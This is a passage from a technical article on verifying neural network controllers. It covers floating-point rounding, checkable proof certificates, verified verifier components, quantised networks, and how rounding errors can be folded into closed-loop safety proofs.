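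Graphics processors make this harder because they add numbers in parallel. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound under floating-point arithmetic, but in 2026 they limit that claim to ordinary processors. Li and colleagues use graphics processors to check control conditions stated over the real numbers, so their proofs need a separate argument about rounding in both the verifier and the controller.

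### Certificates that a small program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A "safe" verdict is harder to confirm, so some verifiers also produce a certificate, a proof that a separate and much simpler program can check.

For a ReLU network, a certificate can list the on and off cases and show that none of them contains a violation. In the first toy loop, suppose the verifier has to rule out a next state x' of 0.5 or more. When x is positive, u = −x and x' = x + u. Adding these equations gives x' = 0, which contradicts x' ≥ 0.5. In larger networks, the certificate gives each constraint a multiplier so that the weighted sum of the constraints is an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 0.5. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare, which it can do with exact fractions. If the check passes, the proof is valid even if the verifier rounded while finding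 the multipliers.

The proof checker must be reliable too. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the ReLU verifier Marabou produces checkable proofs, but its built-in checker is a C++ program that itself uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that later work led to the first certified checker for network verification.

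Certificates also take up a lot of memory, and the verifier has to switch off optimisations that the proof format doesn't support, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that shortens the proofs by 37% to 82% on average and the checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The organisers of the network competition hope to require certificates eventually, but did not in 2026.

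For sigmoid and tanh networks, a checker would also have to confirm that each line or polynomial stays on the correct side of the curve, which takes more than adding up linear constraints. Entesari and Fazlyab's method turns several steps of a closed loop with a linear plant into one ReLU network, so the same kind of certificate could in principle cover those steps. The certificate would still be a proof about real numbers, so it would remove the verifier's errors but not those of the deployed controller.

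### Verifying the verifier

Developers could instead prove that the verifier itself is correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes this as close to infeasible for a mature tool, but it is possible for individual parts. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, used the verification language Dafny to prove that the part of the verifier VeRAPAk that divides up the input set terminates and has a correct structure. The proof doesn't cover the interchangeable routines that check each subset, where errors in the network's bounds would occur.

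Sirman and colleagues' closed-loop proof for the antibiotic controller imports Marabou's result about the ReLU network into Rocq as an axiom, so Rocq would not detect an error in that result. A certificate checked by a certified checker could replace the axiom, but the proof would still have to account for rounding in the deployed network.

### Finite precision around the loop

A quantised network stores its numbers with fewer bits, often in fixed-point format, where every number is a multiple of the same small unit. This format can make verification easier because additions are exact, in any order, as long as no number exceeds the format's range. Only multiplications and activation functions need rounding, and the error has a simple limit. *No Soundness in the Real World* therefore describes fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to obtain proofs that hold for the deployed network.

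In the second toy loop, suppose the controller rounds −tanh(x) to the nearest multiple of 1/256. This changes the command by at most 1/512, or about 0.002, so the next state lies within ±0.240 instead of ±0.238. An error in the tanh routine would widen this range a little more.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites two ways to analyse such networks: QNNVerifier, which uses software model checking, and a mixed-integer method for floating-point networks. But results about a network alone don't show how its rounding errors affect the plant over time.

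*Automated formal synthesis of provably safe digital controllers for continuous plants* describes a method that accounts for finite-precision arithmetic when designing conventional controllers for linear plants.

For neural controllers, *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the invariant-based approach to errors in sensing, computation and actuation. The paper models the control loop as a game in which one player chooses the control actions and the other disturbs them. A proof that the first player can always keep the system safe covers every disturbance within the assumed limits, for unlimited time.

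The car from the earlier invariant example shows the effect. Its controller had to satisfy p + Tv > 0 for position p, velocity v and decision interval T. If the measured position can be wrong by up to s and the velocity by up to e, the condition for the measured position and commanded velocity becomes

p + Tv > s + Te

With T = 1, s = 0.01 and e = 0.001, the left-hand side must exceed 0.011 instead of 0. The argument depends only on the size of the errors, so it applies to both smooth and ReLU networks. The engineer still has to prove that the rounding error in the deployed network stays within e.

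Reachability tools can treat rounding in the same way, as a small disturbance w added to each command. For a linear plant, the next state becomes Ax + B(u + w), with w between −e and e. A star set can represent this exactly with one extra weight for each command at each step.

### Which proof deserves more trust

A "safe" verdict from a rigorous over-approximation can be more trustworthy than one from an exact method that runs in ordinary floating point, because the over-approximation's error bound includes the verifier's rounding. The exact method's guarantee holds only for exact arithmetic, which floating point doesn't provide. If the bound also includes the deployed network's rounding, the proof applies to the running network. This needn't loosen the bound much. The rounding error of 0.00003 calculated above for a 32-bit neuron is about 300 times smaller than the Chebyshev cubic's error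 bound in the second toy loop.

Rounding errors can make a computed range too small even when the method over-approximates. In the second toy loop, linear relaxation gives exactly the true range, so if the tool doesn't round outward, even a tiny error can exclude part of that range.

Exact methods keep their advantage for "unsafe" verdicts, because an engineer can run the deployed network from the reported initial state and see whether the violation occurs. For ReLU controllers, an exact proof of safety can also be as trustworthy as one from a rigorous over-approximation, provided that the model includes the deployment's rounding as a disturbance and an independent checker confirms the certificate. Exact methods would then settle cases that the over-approximation leaves "unknown".

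When an exact tool produces no certificates, an engineer can still use it to check a stricter requirement. If the unsafe states begin at 1.5, for example, the engineer can try to prove that the state never reaches 1.49. This margin protects against small numerical errors in the final comparison, but not against a solver that wrongly discards a whole star.
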